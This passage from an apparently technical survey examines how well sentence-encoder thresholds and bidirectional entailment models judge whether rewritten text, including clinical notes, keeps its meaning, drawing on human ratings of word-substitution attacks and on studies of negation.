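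A cosine threshold on word vectors is better at rejecting antonyms than synonyms of the wrong sense. In "I highly recommend it", "recommend" means to express a good opinion, so "commend" is a valid synonym but "urge", which WordNet lists under another sense of "recommend", is not. Chiang and Lee measured how well the threshold separates right-sense synonyms from other words, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. The threshold scored 0.98 against antonyms and only 0.63 against wrong-sense synonyms.

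Chiang and Lee judged replacements against WordNet rather than using human raters, so they count an acceptable replacement as invalid if WordNet does not list it. The two standards roughly agree, at least for PWWS. Chiang and Lee found that 20% of its 26,600 replacements matched the original word's sense, and Hauser and colleagues' workers rated 13% of its substitutions above 5.

TextFooler compares each candidate with the previous version of the text instead of the original, and Hauser and colleagues also measured the effect of this choice. On news items, the attack succeeded 88.8% of the time with no sentence constraint and 85.0% with the constraint as implemented. When they kept the threshold but compared each candidate with the original, success fell to 25.0%. On Yelp reviews, the corresponding rates were 91.4%, 90.5% and 49.2%. The constraint as implemented hardly restricted the attack,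 so poor ratings of TextFooler's output are weak evidence against using a sentence encoder to compare every candidate with the original.

### A different encoder

Herel and colleagues blame the encoder more than the threshold. In their example, the Universal Sentence Encoder gives "This movie is so good" a cosine similarity of 0.90 with "This movie is so bad" and 0.89 with "This movie is so tasty", so any threshold that accepts "tasty" also accepts "bad". Their own Semantics-Preserving-Encoder gives 0.63 for "bad" and 0.95 for "tasty", which is the right order if "tasty" can describe a film.

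To compare the encoders under attack, they ran TextFooler with each and had five annotators judge up to 100 successful perturbations per setting. The annotators rated from 1 to 4 whether each pair had similar meanings, and a pair passed if its average rating was at least 2.5. What they call the real attack success rate is the attack success rate multiplied by the share of successful perturbations that passed. The table shows both rates, with the share that passed in brackets.

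| Dataset | Universal Sentence Encoder: reported and real success | Semantics-Preserving-Encoder: reported and real success |
|---|---|---|
| Offensive tweets | 75.4%, 20.4% (27%) | 68.3%, 30.7% (45%) |
| Hate speech tweets | 69.1%, 27.0% (39%) | 65.6%, 45.9% (70%) |
| Rotten Tomatoes film reviews | 96.4%, 41.5% (43%) | 89.0%, 61.4% (69%) |
| Yelp reviews | 90.5%, 7.2% (8%) | 87.4%, 36.7% (42%) |

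The new encoder does better on all four datasets. Its reported success rate is only three to seven points lower, so a stricter threshold alone is unlikely to explain the gain. Even so, annotators rejected more than half of its reported successes on offensive tweets and Yelp reviews.

The comparison probably makes the new encoder look slightly better than it is. Herel and colleagues picked the encoder's seven component classifiers from more than 40 by testing them on 400 rated pairs from Morris and colleagues, which came from the same kind of attack on similar reviews. Some of the seven were also trained on Yelp reviews and film-review sentiment. The annotators also judged whether the meanings were "similar", the word Morris and colleagues warn against.

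With TFAdjusted's search and the new encoder, annotators accepted 55% to 94% of the successful attacks, but the attack's reported success rate was only 8% to 13%.

### From 28% invalid to 99% invalid

Hauser and colleagues conclude that between 96% and 99% of successful attacks fail to preserve meaning. No rater judged whole texts to produce this figure. Hauser and colleagues estimated it from the ratings of single substitutions, counting a text as valid only if every substitution in it is valid. If $q$ is the share of valid substitutions and $p(i)$ is the share of successful attacks that change $i$ words, then

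$$P(\text{valid attack}) \approx \sum_i p(i)\, q^i.$$

For TextFooler, $q$ is 0.24, so a text with one changed word has a 24% chance of being valid. The chance falls to about 6% with two changed words and about 1% with three. Averaged over the number of words that TextFooler changes, the chance is around 4%.

Hauser and colleagues admit that the formula wrongly assumes substitutions are independent, but they think its estimate is still too high, because readers become less forgiving as the number of changes grows. The estimate could also be too low, because some texts may tolerate substitutions better than others, so that valid substitutions cluster together. In the extreme case, where all the substitutions in a text are valid or all are invalid, 24% of texts would be valid however many words changed. Herel and colleagues' annotators, who judged whole texts by a looser standard, passed between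 8% and 43% of TextFooler's successful attacks with its usual encoder.

*How do humans perceive adversarial text?* reports that participants gave 28% of altered reviews a different sentiment label from the original. They mislabelled 11% of unaltered reviews, so the attacks account for about 17 of the 28 percentage points. For the TextFooler attack, the error rate was not significantly higher than for unaltered text, although its meaning score was only 2.47 out of 4. A review altered by TextFooler usually keeps its sentiment but loses some of its content, which would be acceptable when testing a sentiment classifier but not in a clinical note.

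The survey sampled evenly across different amounts of alteration, up to 40% of the words, so its percentages do not describe each attack's usual output. This may be why its findings on GeneticAttack differ from those of Morris and colleagues. A faster version of that attack had the survey's best meaning score, 2.67, but it never changes more than 20% of the words, and changing more words lowered the scores.

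Wang, Xu and colleagues (2021) built the *Adversarial GLUE* benchmark by applying 14 attack methods to five language tasks and having people check the results. Only about 10% of the generated examples passed, which required at least four of five annotators to agree on the original label. The other 90% include ambiguous texts as well as texts whose correct answer changed, so 90% is not the rate at which meaning changed. The average score of ELECTRA, a strong model at the time, still fell from 93.16 on the ordinary tasks to 41.69 on the checked benchmark. Because the benchmark keeps examples that fool several models, this fall shows that some valid changes cause errors, but not how often they do.

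Tonni, Faustini and Dras (2025) conducted the most recent of these studies, *Some Odd Adversarial Perturbations and the Notion of Adversarial Closeness*. They had crowd workers compare TextFooler's output with the originals on a scale from 1 (very close) to 5 (very different). The average was 2.94 for film reviews and 2.82 for Trustpilot customer reviews. Only 17% of the film review pairs and 10% of the Trustpilot pairs received a 1. Altered names were rated as more different, averaging 3.12. In one review, TextFooler changed "the us and china" to "the us and porcelain".

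Tonni and colleagues then added constraints that protect names, block mismatched inflections and exclude foreign words, and the Trustpilot average improved to 2.54. That gain is probably inflated, because they tried the constraints only on the 449 pairs with the worst ratings, most of which came from a single worker, and kept the new version only where its rating was better. Rating the same pairs again without changing them would also have produced some improvements.

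### Why reported successes concentrate a filter's errors

In nearly all of these studies, people rated altered texts that had already changed a model's output. These texts are a biased sample of what the filter accepts. An example with invented figures shows how large the bias can be.

Suppose an attack generates 1,000 candidates, of which 600 change the meaning, and a good filter passes 5% of those 600 (30 texts) and 90% of the other 400 (360 texts). Of the 390 accepted texts, 7.7% are invalid. Now suppose the model's output changes on 80% of the invalid texts, often because the correct answer has changed, and on 5% of the valid ones. The tester then reports 24 invalid successes and 18 valid ones, so 57% of the reported successes are invalid.

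The same result follows from multiplying odds:

$$\frac{600}{400} \times \frac{0.05}{0.90} \times \frac{0.80}{0.05} = 1.5 \times \frac{1}{18} \times 16 \approx 1.33.$$

The filter divides the odds that a text is invalid by 18, and looking only at successes multiplies them by 16, which undoes almost all of the filter's work. Changing one assumption at a time gives:

| Assumption changed | Invalid share of accepted texts | Reported successes | Invalid share of successes |
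|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.7% | 42 | 57% |
| The model's output changes on 1% of valid texts, not 5% | 7.7% | About 28 | 87% |
| The filter passes 1% of invalid texts and 45% of valid ones | 3.2% | About 14 | 35% |
| Only 100 of the 1,000 candidates change the meaning | 0.6% | About 45 | 9% |

The model in the second row is more robust and makes fewer real errors, so a larger share of its apparent errors are the filter's mistakes. A filter that was good enough for testing a fragile classifier may not be for testing a more robust one. The last row suggests that better candidates can help more than a stricter filter.

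The example treats candidates as a fixed batch, but an attack searches for them, which should make the bias worse. Hauser and colleagues' word counts show that TextFooler was removing words that signal the right answer. In the news data, which has four topics, 67% of the words it replaced were relatively most common in articles on the correct topic, compared with only 25% of the replacements, the share expected by chance.

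This also limits what we can learn about filters from the human ratings. A filter's false-accept rate could be 5% even if annotators reject 57% of an attack's successes, as in the example. To measure the false-accept and false-reject rates, people would have to rate a sample of all the candidates, including those that the filter discarded and those that left the model's output unchanged. None of these studies did that for a sentence threshold.

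### When loose constraints are defensible

One possible defence of the attacks is that they never needed to preserve meaning exactly. Morris and colleagues accept that some attack scenarios call for looser constraints than theirs. *How do humans perceive adversarial text?* similarly argues that the right criteria depend on the threat and that its results do not make any attack "worse than claimed". For six of the nine attacks in the survey, no other attack does better on every criterion.

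A spammer, for instance, needs a message that gets past the spam filter and still sells the product, so the attack works even if the new wording describes the product a little differently. In the Trustpilot experiment, the classifier guessed the reviewer's gender, and a reviewer who wants to hide it might accept less precise wording.

The defence of loose constraints has limits. Even the spammer's altered message must remain spam, so the correct label has to stay the same. An attack that succeeds under loose constraints shows that someone can get a useful text past the classifier, but not that the classifier gives different answers to texts with the same meaning. A hospital testing a system on reworded notes usually wants to know whether rewording alone changes the answer, and a looser filter only adds false alarms to that test.

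### Paraphrases written by language models

Almost all of these ratings concern attacks that swap individual words. Many testers now have a language model rewrite the whole text instead, as Alkaeed and colleagues did with their exam questions, and the ratings only partly apply to such rewrites. Tonni and colleagues leave human judgements of these rewrites to future work. They cite earlier research by members of their team in which language models often produced texts that differed significantly from the originals.

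A capable language model asked to keep the meaning should produce fewer invalid candidates than a list of neighbouring words, and a fixed set of rewrites involves no search for edits that change the output. Both differences should reduce the share of invalid texts among reported failures. But false rejects may become more common, because a faithful rewrite can change most of the words. A threshold of 0.98, set on reviews with a few swapped words, might discard rewrite A of the running note, which only spells out the abbreviations. Nobody in these studies calibrated a sentence threshold on such rewrites.

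The remaining errors will also be harder for people to catch. A crowd worker needs no special knowledge to see that "clever smithereens" is wrong, but a rater without clinical training will find no such clue in Rewrite D of the running note.

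## How entailment models test for equal meaning

An entailment model takes two texts together as input and predicts whether one follows from the other. This suits a meaning-preservation filter better than measuring similarity does, because "reports shortness of breath" and "denies shortness of breath" are very similar but contradict each other.

### Three probabilities and a two-way rule

In natural language inference (NLI), the task behind the SNLI and MultiNLI datasets, a model takes an ordered pair of texts, a premise and a hypothesis. It outputs three probabilities that add up to 1: $e$ that the premise entails the hypothesis, $c$ that the premise contradicts it, and $n$ that the premise does neither (neutral). Entailment is looser here than in formal logic. The premise entails the hypothesis if someone who accepted the premise would normally conclude, possibly using everyday knowledge,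 that the hypothesis is true.

Most NLI models are cross-encoders, so they can compare "denies" in one text directly with "reports" in the other. They also keep the trained classifier that a cosine filter built on Sentence-BERT leaves out.

A filter runs the model twice, once in each direction. If $x$ is the original and $x'$ the rewrite, the bidirectional rule accepts $x'$ when

$$\min(e_{x \to x'},\, e_{x' \to x}) \ge \tau_{ent} \quad \text{and} \quad \max(c_{x \to x'},\, c_{x' \to x}) < \tau_{con}.$$

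The contradiction threshold matters only when the entailment threshold is fairly low. A pair with $e \ge 0.9$ cannot have $c$ above 0.1, so a limit of $\tau_{con} = 0.2$ would reject no additional pairs. With $\tau_{ent} = 0.6$, the same limit would reject a pair scored 0.65 for entailment, 0.05 for neutral and 0.30 for contradiction.

Taking the minimum is stricter than taking the average. *MENLI* (Chen and Eger, 2022) averages the two directions to score machine translations. A rewrite that scores 0.98 one way and 0.52 the other averages 0.75, so it would pass a threshold of 0.7 even though entailment in one direction is about as likely as not. Averaging suits *MENLI*'s purpose of ranking texts, but a filter has to reject a rewrite that scores low in either direction.

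### Why one direction is not enough

"Chest pain at rest" entails "chest pain", but the reverse is not true. A filter that checks only whether the original entails the rewrite will therefore accept a rewrite that omits "at rest", a detail that can separate an urgent case from a routine one.

Negation reverses the direction of entailment between a general phrase and a more specific one. By clinical convention, "denies chest pain" means that the patient reports none, so it entails "denies chest pain at rest". The reverse doesn't hold, because a patient who denies pain at rest may still have it when climbing stairs.

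| Original | Rewrite | Original entails rewrite? | Rewrite entails original? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has chest pain at rest | Has chest pain | Yes | No |
| Has chest pain | Has chest pain at rest | No | Yes |
| Denies chest pain | Denies chest pain at rest | Yes | No |
| Denies chest pain at rest | Denies chest pain | No | Yes |

A check that tests only whether the original entails the rewrite would accept the rewrites in the first and third rows. One of them deletes words and the other adds words, so banning only deletions or only additions would not fix the check. Requiring entailment in both directions rejects all four rewrites.

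One-way entailment is enough for some other tasks. A summary should follow from its source document but need not entail it, and Chen and Eger check only one direction when they compare the two. A tester who only needs the label to stay the same might also accept the first row, if the classifier's task is to flag chest pain of any kind.

Checking for contradiction alone is weaker still. Someone who wants paraphrases should discard pairs that the NLI model labels neutral as well as those it labels contradictory. *Sentence Smith* (Li, Michail and colleagues, 2025) uses an NLI model for the opposite purpose, to confirm that a sentence's meaning has changed. It converts a sentence into a graph of who does what to whom, edits the graph, generates a new sentence from it, and keeps the pair only if the model labels it contradictory with more than 90% confidence. Two annotators checked 200 of these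 pairs and judged that the meaning had changed in 98% to 100% of them, depending on the annotator and the source dataset.

This is good evidence that a confident contradiction means a changed meaning. But every edit was designed to change the meaning, so the result doesn't show how often the model would reject a valid rewrite. In the larger of the two datasets, 36.5% of the surviving pairs came from adding a negation and 30.4% from substituting an antonym, but only 9.6% came from deleting a detail and 8.2% from using a broader term. The original often still entails a sentence with a deleted detail or a broader term, so a contradiction check tends to miss these edits.

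### Equivalence depends on background knowledge

"No hx of MI" and "has never had a heart attack" are equivalent only to a reader who knows the abbreviations and knows that a myocardial infarction is a heart attack. If $K$ stands for that background knowledge, the filter is really testing whether

$$K \wedge x \models x' \quad \text{and} \quad K \wedge x' \models x,$$

where $\models$ means "entails". A model that lacks the relevant part of $K$ should return "neutral", because from what it has learned the two statements are unrelated. The filter then rejects a valid rewrite.

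Nighojkar and Licato (2021), in *Improving Paraphrase Detection with the Adversarial Paraphrasing Task*, give an example of this with general knowledge. A paraphrase system changed "a federal magistrate in Fort Lauderdale" to one "in Fort Lauderdale, Florida", and the NLI model did not classify the sentences as equivalent. They attribute this to the model's lack of information about where Fort Lauderdale is. Missing knowledge can also cause a false accept. The same model classified "Break a leg!" and "Fracture a leg!" as equivalent because it did not recognise the idiom for "good luck".

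The tester has to decide what background knowledge to include in $K$. Standard terminology belongs there, but clinical inference is more doubtful, because a rewrite that replaces a list of findings with the diagnosis they imply would reveal the answer to a diagnostic question. Requiring entailment in both directions blocks most such rewrites, since a diagnosis rarely implies each particular finding.

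### The rule applied to the running note

A careful reader with clinical knowledge would give these answers for the note "Pt c/o CP, denies SOB. No hx of MI." The answers come from reasoning about the texts, not from model scores.

| Rewrite | Original to rewrite | Rewrite to original | Ruling |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: abbreviations expanded correctly | Entailment | Entailment | Accept |
| B: "denies SOB" becomes "reports SOB" | Contradiction | Contradiction | Reject |
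| C: "No hx of MI" becomes "Hx of MI" | Contradiction | Contradiction | Reject |
| D: "MI" expanded as "mitral insufficiency" | Neutral | Neutral | Reject |
| E: "CP" becomes "chest discomfort" | Entailment | Neutral | Reject |

Checking rewrites B and C requires almost no medical knowledge because "SOB" and "MI" appear unchanged in both texts. A general-purpose model could detect the contradiction without having learned what either abbreviation stands for.

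Classifying both rewrites A and D correctly is harder. A model that cannot interpret clinical abbreviations would return "neutral" for both, which is wrong for A and correct for D only by luck. A model that has learned that "MI" can mean either condition might accept both. To accept A and reject D, a model has to infer which meaning the writer intended, and a four-word history provides little context.

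Rewrite E fails because pain implies discomfort but not the reverse. The rule would reject it even for the triage tool, which could safely accept it.

### Mutual implication as a definition of paraphrase

Nighojkar and Licato justify the bidirectional rule with inferentialism, the philosophical view that a statement's meaning lies in what follows from it and what it follows from. On this view, two sentences with the same meaning should entail each other, which Nighojkar and Licato call mutual implication. For their experiments, they assume that two sentences are paraphrases if and only if this relation holds. In a companion paper, *Mutual Implication as a Measure of Textual Equivalence* (2021), they propose it more cautiously, as a complement to existing measures that has its own limitations.

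Their adversarial paraphrasing task asks for sentence pairs that entail each other but look as different as possible. Crowd workers received a sentence and wrote another from which a reader could infer the original, and vice versa. An NLI model decided whether the pair was mutually implicative. BLEURT, a similarity score trained on human ratings, measured how alike the sentences looked. With $mi$ equal to 1 for a mutually implicative pair and 0 otherwise, the payment in dollars was

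$$\text{reward} = \frac{mi}{(1 + e^{5 \cdot \text{BLEURT}})^2}.$$

A worker earned almost a dollar for a pair with a BLEURT score of −1, 25 cents at a score of 0, and nothing if the model classified the sentences as not entailing each other. Workers made 5,007 attempts. The model classified 64.6% as entailing each other, and 53.1% also had a BLEURT score low enough to pass the task.

Some of the pairs show why a low similarity score is a poor reason to reject a rewrite. The NLI model correctly accepted "Treatment successful." and "The treatment was succesful." [sic] as equal in meaning, even though their BLEURT score was −0.871. Clinical shorthand and its expansions often differ in this way.

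Nighojkar and Licato then tested a paraphrase detector trained on pairs of tweets. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, it scored 0.36 on an established set of news paraphrases but only 0.22 on the new pairs. After further training on human-written and machine-generated pairs from the task, it reached 0.53 on new pairs held back for testing.

These results do not show that the NLI model's judgments of meaning match people's, because the model supplied all the labels. The detector may have learned to reproduce those labels, including the wrong ones. The payment scheme probably made wrong labels more common. Workers could press a "Check" button to see what a sentence would earn and revise it as often as they liked, so they were searching for sentences that the model would accept. Like the adversarial attacks in the previous section, such a search raises the share of false accepts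 among the sentences that pass a filter. The 35.4% of attempts that the model rejected may also include false rejects, since workers were told to keep the meaning, but nobody checked how many of those attempts kept it.

Babakov and colleagues built the Mutual Implication Score from NLI predictions in both directions. *Don't lose the message while paraphrasing* (2023) uses it to check rewrites of informal text in a formal style. On such rewrites, the score's rank correlation with human judgement was between 0.62 and 0.77, depending on the dataset, among the highest of many measures compared. As with the similarity benchmarks, a correlation over the whole range of quality does not give the error rate at any particular threshold.

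### Entailment against similarity

Chen and Eger make a more direct comparison, using test cases they built from a reference sentence and two alternatives. One is a paraphrase worded as differently as possible, and the other is nearly identical to the reference but contains an error. For "Bilateral trade has increased to more than $100 billion a year", the paraphrase writes out "one hundred billion dollars" and the corrupted version says "$814 billion". A measure passes a test case if it scores the paraphrase higher, so guessing would pass about half the time.

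The table shows how often each measure passed on errors that affected the content, such as a wrong number, name or pronoun, an omission, or an added negation. The last column gives its correlation with human ratings of ordinary machine translations.

| Measure | How it works | Passed, content errors | Correlation with human ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU | Word overlap | 27.2% | 0.380 |
| BERTScore | Similarity of token vectors | 60.9% | 0.620 |
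| COMET | Trained on ratings of translations | 67.0% | 0.676 |
| BARTScore-F | Probability of generating one text from the other | 77.8% | 0.593 |
| BLEURT | Trained on human ratings | 79.8% | 0.708 |
| NLI, RoBERTa model | Entailment, averaged over both directions | 92.1% | 0.451 |
| NLI, DeBERTa model | Entailment, averaged over both directions | 92.3% | 0.439 |

BLEU does worse than guessing because the corrupted text shares more words with the reference. The two NLI models are clearly best at catching content errors but among the worst at grading translations. Chen and Eger think unsuitable training data may explain the poor grading. Poor grading matters less for a filter, because it does not have to decide which of two flawed translations is worse.

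The NLI models also scored around chance on fluency errors, when the corrupted text had a typo, shuffled words or a verb that did not agree with its subject. Much of this is harmless in a meaning-preservation filter, because a misspelled word usually keeps its meaning. Shuffled words are more worrying, since a new order can change who did what.

None of these measures is the cosine of two sentence vectors, so the comparison with sentence-encoder filters is indirect. It also tests ranking, not thresholds. In one example, the reference sentence puts deaths from air pollution at 1.3 million a year. BLEURT scored a version with 6.9 million higher than a paraphrase that spelled out "one point three million". The RoBERTa model ranked them correctly, giving the paraphrase 0.783 and the wrong number 0.000, but an entailment threshold of 0.8 would have rejected both.

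Scores depend heavily on how difficult the test cases are. When Chen and Eger put both a wrong number and a negation into the same sentence, accuracy rose by an average of 0.28 across the measures. Single changes in an otherwise identical text are therefore the hardest errors to catch, and word-substitution attacks produce exactly this kind of change. At about the same time, another team reported accuracies mostly above 95% for similarity measures, but its test did not compare a differently worded paraphrase with an error that was nearly identical to the original text.

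Chen and Eger also mixed each existing measure $M$ with an NLI score $N$, after rescaling both to run from 0 to 1:

$$C = w \cdot N + (1 - w) \cdot M.$$

For translations, a weight of 0.2 or 0.3 worked best. At 0.2, the accuracy of MoverScore, another measure based on token vectors, rose from 48% to 66% across all error types, and its correlation with human ratings rose from 0.57 to 0.61. For summaries, the best weight was 0.8.

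A weighted mixture of entailment and similarity scores is a poor rule for a filter because high similarity can outweigh a contradiction. With a weight of $w = 0.2$ on entailment, a rewrite that gets 0 for entailment and 0.98 for similarity still scores 0.784. Requiring each score to pass its own threshold avoids this problem.

Alkaeed and colleagues justify using entailment partly with two figures they misread. They write that 38% of the perturbations in Morris and colleagues' study changed the meaning, but that figure is for grammatical errors. They also say that NLI measures are 15% to 30% more robust than BERT-based ones, but Chen and Eger report that range as the gain from adding an NLI score to existing measures. The accuracies in the table are better evidence for their choice than either figure.

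### Entailment inside an attack

Roth, Jauregi Unanue and colleagues (2024), in *A Constraint-Enforcing Reward for Adversarial Attacks on Text Classifiers*, used an NLI model to constrain an attack. They trained a paraphrase system by reinforcement learning to fool sentiment classifiers. A rewrite earned a reward for lowering the classifier's confidence in the correct label, but earned nothing if it broke any of five constraints:

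- The NLI model must give a probability below 0.2 that the rewrite contradicts the original.
- The cosine similarity between the two sentence vectors must be at least 0.8.
- Another model must give a probability of at least 0.5 that the sentence is linguistically acceptable.
- The lengths must be within 30 characters of each other.
- The rewrite must not start or end with a linking phrase such as "however", unless the original does.

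The NLI constraint is meant to keep the correct label the same, and it rules out only contradiction. A rewrite with probabilities of 0.05 for entailment, 0.80 for neutral and 0.15 for contradiction would satisfy it. The sentence encoder must then detect any lost or added information, using a looser threshold than most of the attacks described earlier use.

One accepted attack rewrites "The net sales decreased to EUR 49.8 million from EUR 59.9 million" to say that net sales "were limited to EUR 49.8 million from EUR 59." The earlier figure has lost its decimal and the word "million", so the rewrite literally describes an enormous increase. Most readers would guess that something is missing and still see a fall in sales, so the label is probably still correct even though the meaning has changed. An accurate model applying the bidirectional rule would reject the rewrite, because neither sentence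 implies the other's earlier sales figure.

Roth and colleagues added the last two constraints by trial and error, after seeing the trained system's output. Without a ban, the system could soften a sentence by adding "however" or "nonetheless" without contradicting anything. A system trained against a filter will learn to exploit whatever the filter fails to check, and banning a few phrases prevents only the problems someone has already noticed.

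### Overlap shortcuts and short training sentences

NLI models can reach the right label for the wrong reason. In many training pairs, the entailed hypothesis repeats words from the premise, so a model can do well by predicting entailment whenever the overlap is high. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen published the HANS test set in 2019 to expose this shortcut. "The doctor was paid by the actor" contains all the words of "The doctor paid the actor" but does not entail it, and models trained on MultiNLI usually predicted that it did. Nighojkar and Licato cite a related result in which accuracy on SNLI fell from 92% to 62% after researchers filtered out examples that such shortcuts could solve.

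The texts a filter compares usually overlap heavily, since most one-word perturbations repeat everything except the changed word. "Wife reports patient fell" and "Patient reports wife fell" contain the same words but differ in who fell. A model that relies on word overlap would accept that pair in both directions, so testing both directions would not catch the change in meaning.

Chen and Eger's results suggest that the problem is less severe for wrong names and numbers. They compared two sets of paraphrases of the same sentences, one much further from the original wording than the other. The NLI measures lost only 0.02 in accuracy on the more distant set, while some other measures lost up to 0.15. Their RoBERTa model had also been trained on ANLI, a dataset that people wrote to fool NLI models. But most of the errors they tested replace or insert a word, whereas HANS keeps the words and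 changes how they relate, so a model can be good at catching replaced or inserted words and still miss a swapped subject and object.

Entailment models are also weaker on long texts. Chen and Eger point out that typical NLI datasets contain many artificial sentences such as "A girl is playing on a piano", and that most NLI models work on sentences rather than documents. They suspect this held their models back when the premise was a whole news article. A medical exam question can be a paragraph long and list a dozen findings, only one of which has been altered.

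Splitting the texts into sentences did not help in Chen and Eger's experiments. SummaC scores pairs of sentences and combines the results. Its zero-shot version was 53% accurate on their adversarial summaries, compared with 72% for the same NLI model when given the whole texts. The result also depends on how a filter combines the sentence scores. If nine sentences of a ten-sentence note score 1 and the altered one scores 0, a filter that averages the scores gets 0.9 and may pass the note, while one that takes the minimum gets 0 and rejects it. However, taking the minimum can also reject a good rewrite that splits or merges sentences, because one of them may be left without a close match.

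### What the probabilities mean

An entailment probability of 0.9 means that the model is right nine times out of ten only if the model is calibrated, so that its confidence matches its accuracy. A model calibrated on image captions may not be calibrated on clinical notes, so each threshold is specific to a model and task. Roth and colleagues, who want to discard contradictions, reject a pair at a contradiction probability of 0.2, while Li and colleagues, who want to collect them, require more than 0.9. A tester cannot predict from either threshold how many false accepts to expect on other texts.

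The examples that Chen and Eger print have scores near the extremes, such as 0.951 for a paraphrase and 0.000 for a sentence with the wrong pronoun. They picked these examples to show the NLI model succeeding where another measure failed, so the scores may not be typical. The exact threshold matters most for borderline pairs such as rewrite E and hardly affects pairs with scores this extreme.

Requiring two passes also raises the number of false rejects. Suppose the model recognises a valid entailment 90% of the time in each direction. The filter then accepts 81% of valid rewrites if the errors in the two directions are independent, 90% if they always coincide, and 80% in the worst case, where they never coincide.

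### Clinical training data

MedNLI is the main dataset for training models to recognize entailment in clinical language. Romanov and Shivade built its roughly 14,000 labelled sentence pairs from MIMIC-III, a database of hospital records. It is about a fortieth the size of SNLI, a general-language dataset, so developers usually train a model on general pairs first and then on the clinical ones. Alkaeed and colleagues report that Romanov and Shivade found both transfer from SNLI and added medical knowledge helpful. They also cite later work that improved results on MedNLI by using the Unified Medical Language System, a large thesaurus that links different names for the same medical concept.

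This training supplies part of the background knowledge $K$. A model trained on entailment pairs containing "MI" and "heart attack" is less likely to return "neutral" for rewrite A, and a thesaurus can connect terms that never appeared together in training. Neither the training nor the thesaurus guarantees that the model will interpret an ambiguous abbreviation correctly. The dataset also tests whether a note entails a short statement, not the reverse, so a high score does not measure how well a model identifies two full versions of a note as equivalent.

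### NLI models and large language models

A tester could instead ask a large language model whether two texts mean the same. Alkaeed and colleagues cite two recent results relevant to this choice. In one, NLI models built on DeBERTa-v3 matched GPT-4o, a general-purpose language model from 2024, at judging answers to questions, with a reported accuracy of 89.9%. The NLI models cost orders of magnitude less to run. In the other, the best language model had an error rate of 21% on PARAPHRASUS, a benchmark of 43,976 sentence pairs from ten datasets.

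These figures are not comparable because the tasks differ. Judging an answer means comparing it with a known correct one, which is often short, while PARAPHRASUS combines datasets that vary in how strictly they define a paraphrase. Neither result involves clinical rewrites, and language models have improved considerably since GPT-4o, so NLI models may no longer match their accuracy. A small NLI model is still better suited to screening large numbers of candidates because it needs less computation. Checking 2,000 rewrites in both directions takes 4,000 passes, but an attack that tests thousands of candidates for every input needs far more.

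A tester can tell a language model which standard to apply. For example, the instructions can specify that "denies" means the symptom is absent, that "discomfort" is not specific enough to replace "pain", or that "MI" in a cardiology note means a heart attack. An NLI model lacks this advantage because it takes no instructions, and its standard is whatever its training labels implied. Alkaeed and colleagues use both, screening the rewrites with an NLI model and then reviewing them with a language model.

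## Negation

In the running note, changing "denies" to "reports" (rewrite B) or deleting "No" (rewrite C) reverses a clinical fact. Sentence encoders often miss such edits. Entailment models should catch more of them, but most of the evidence comes from general English, not clinical notes.

### Cue, scope and focus

A cue is the word, or part of a word, that expresses negation, such as "not", "denies" or the "un-" in "unserviceable". Its scope is the part of the sentence that it negates, and the focus is the part of the scope that the writer mainly means to deny. In "The patient did not take aspirin this morning", the scope of "not" covers the whole event. If the focus is "this morning", the sentence suggests that the patient took aspirin at some other time, and if it is "aspirin", that the patient took a different drug. A speaker would mark the focus by stressing it, but readers of a written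 note have to infer it.

*Learning Robust Negation Text Representations* (Truong, Verspoor and colleagues, 2025) uses four kinds of negation cue from a standard grammar of English. Verbal negation attaches to the verb ("is not flying"), absolute negators include "no" and "never", affixes include "non-" and "-less", and lexical negation replaces a word with one of opposite meaning ("is grounded"). Clinical notes use all four, along with set phrases that have their own conventions. The examples in this table are constructed.

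| Original | Usual meaning | Small edit | New meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denies fever | The patient reports no fever | Reports fever | The patient has a fever |
| Afebrile | No fever | Febrile | Fever |
| No evidence of fracture | The scan shows no fracture | No evidence of new fracture | There may be an old fracture |
| Negative for influenza | The test found no influenza | Negative for influenza A | Influenza B is still possible |
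| Rule out MI | A heart attack is suspected | Ruled out MI | Tests excluded a heart attack |
| No fever, cough or rash | All three are absent | No fever; cough, rash | Only fever is absent |

The edits to "no evidence of", "negative for" and the list change only what the negation cue covers. A filter that counted negation words would get the same number before and after each edit, so it would accept all three. Reordering can do even more damage. "Pt c/o SOB, denies CP" has the same words as the first sentence of the running note, but it swaps the symptom the patient reports with the one the patient denies.

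Negation causes similar problems in maintenance records. "Could not duplicate fault" means that the technician failed to reproduce the fault, which may well return on the next flight. Rewriting it as "no fault" changes the meaning, because the technician did not rule out a fault.

Protecting a list of negation words from replacement does not always prevent a reversal of meaning. TextFooler never replaces "no", "not" or "without", but changing "hardly memorable" to "just memorable", or "impossible" to "conceivable", reverses the meaning without altering any of those words. "Hardly" and "just" are near-synonyms in "had hardly sat down" and "had just sat down", so a method that chooses replacements by word similarity could plausibly swap them. In "impossible", the negation is a prefix, so a list of whole words would have to include every adjective formed this way.

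### Why a sentence and its negation get similar vectors

A sentence and its negation share a topic and nearly all their words, and training rewards encoders mainly for recognising topics. Cao (2025) argues in *Enhancing Negation Awareness in Universal Text Embeddings* that human similarity ratings have the same bias, so "The horse is white" and "The horse is not white" count as fairly similar.

Training data also contain few pairs in which negation decides the answer. *Making Language Models Robust Against Negation* (2025) summarises work by Hossain and colleagues, who found few negation cues in the inference datasets used to train many encoders. Where a cue does appear, deleting it often would not change the correct label. A model that ignored "not" would therefore lose little accuracy in training.

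A constructed example with three dimensions shows how an encoder can register a negation and still give it a high cosine. Suppose the first dimension represents the topic, the second the choice of words, and the third whether the statement is positive or negative. The original is $T = (10, 0, 1)$, a paraphrase is $P = (10, 3, 1)$ and the negation is $N = (10, 0, -1)$. Then

$$\cos(T, P) = \frac{101}{\sqrt{101}\sqrt{110}} \approx 0.958, \qquad \cos(T, N) = \frac{99}{101} \approx 0.980.$$

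The third dimension perfectly separates the negation from the original, but its values are small compared with the topic's, so it barely changes the cosine. Any threshold that accepts the paraphrase also accepts the negation.

### Measurements on sentence encoders

Cao found the same pattern in real encoders. He took the sentence "Polar bear DNA may help fight obesity", along with a paraphrase that people had rated 0.96 out of 1 for similarity and a simple negation of the original.

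| Encoder | Cosine with the paraphrase | Cosine with the negation |
|---|---|---|
| gte-base-en-v1.5 | 0.82 | 0.94 |
| bge-large-en-v1.5 | 0.89 | 0.94 |
| mxbai-embed-large-v1 | 0.89 | 0.93 |
| e5-base-v2 | 0.94 | 0.97 |
| multilingual-e5 | 0.95 | 0.95 |

Four other encoders also scored the negation higher than the paraphrase, so for each one, a region of vectors wide enough to include the paraphrase would include the negation too.

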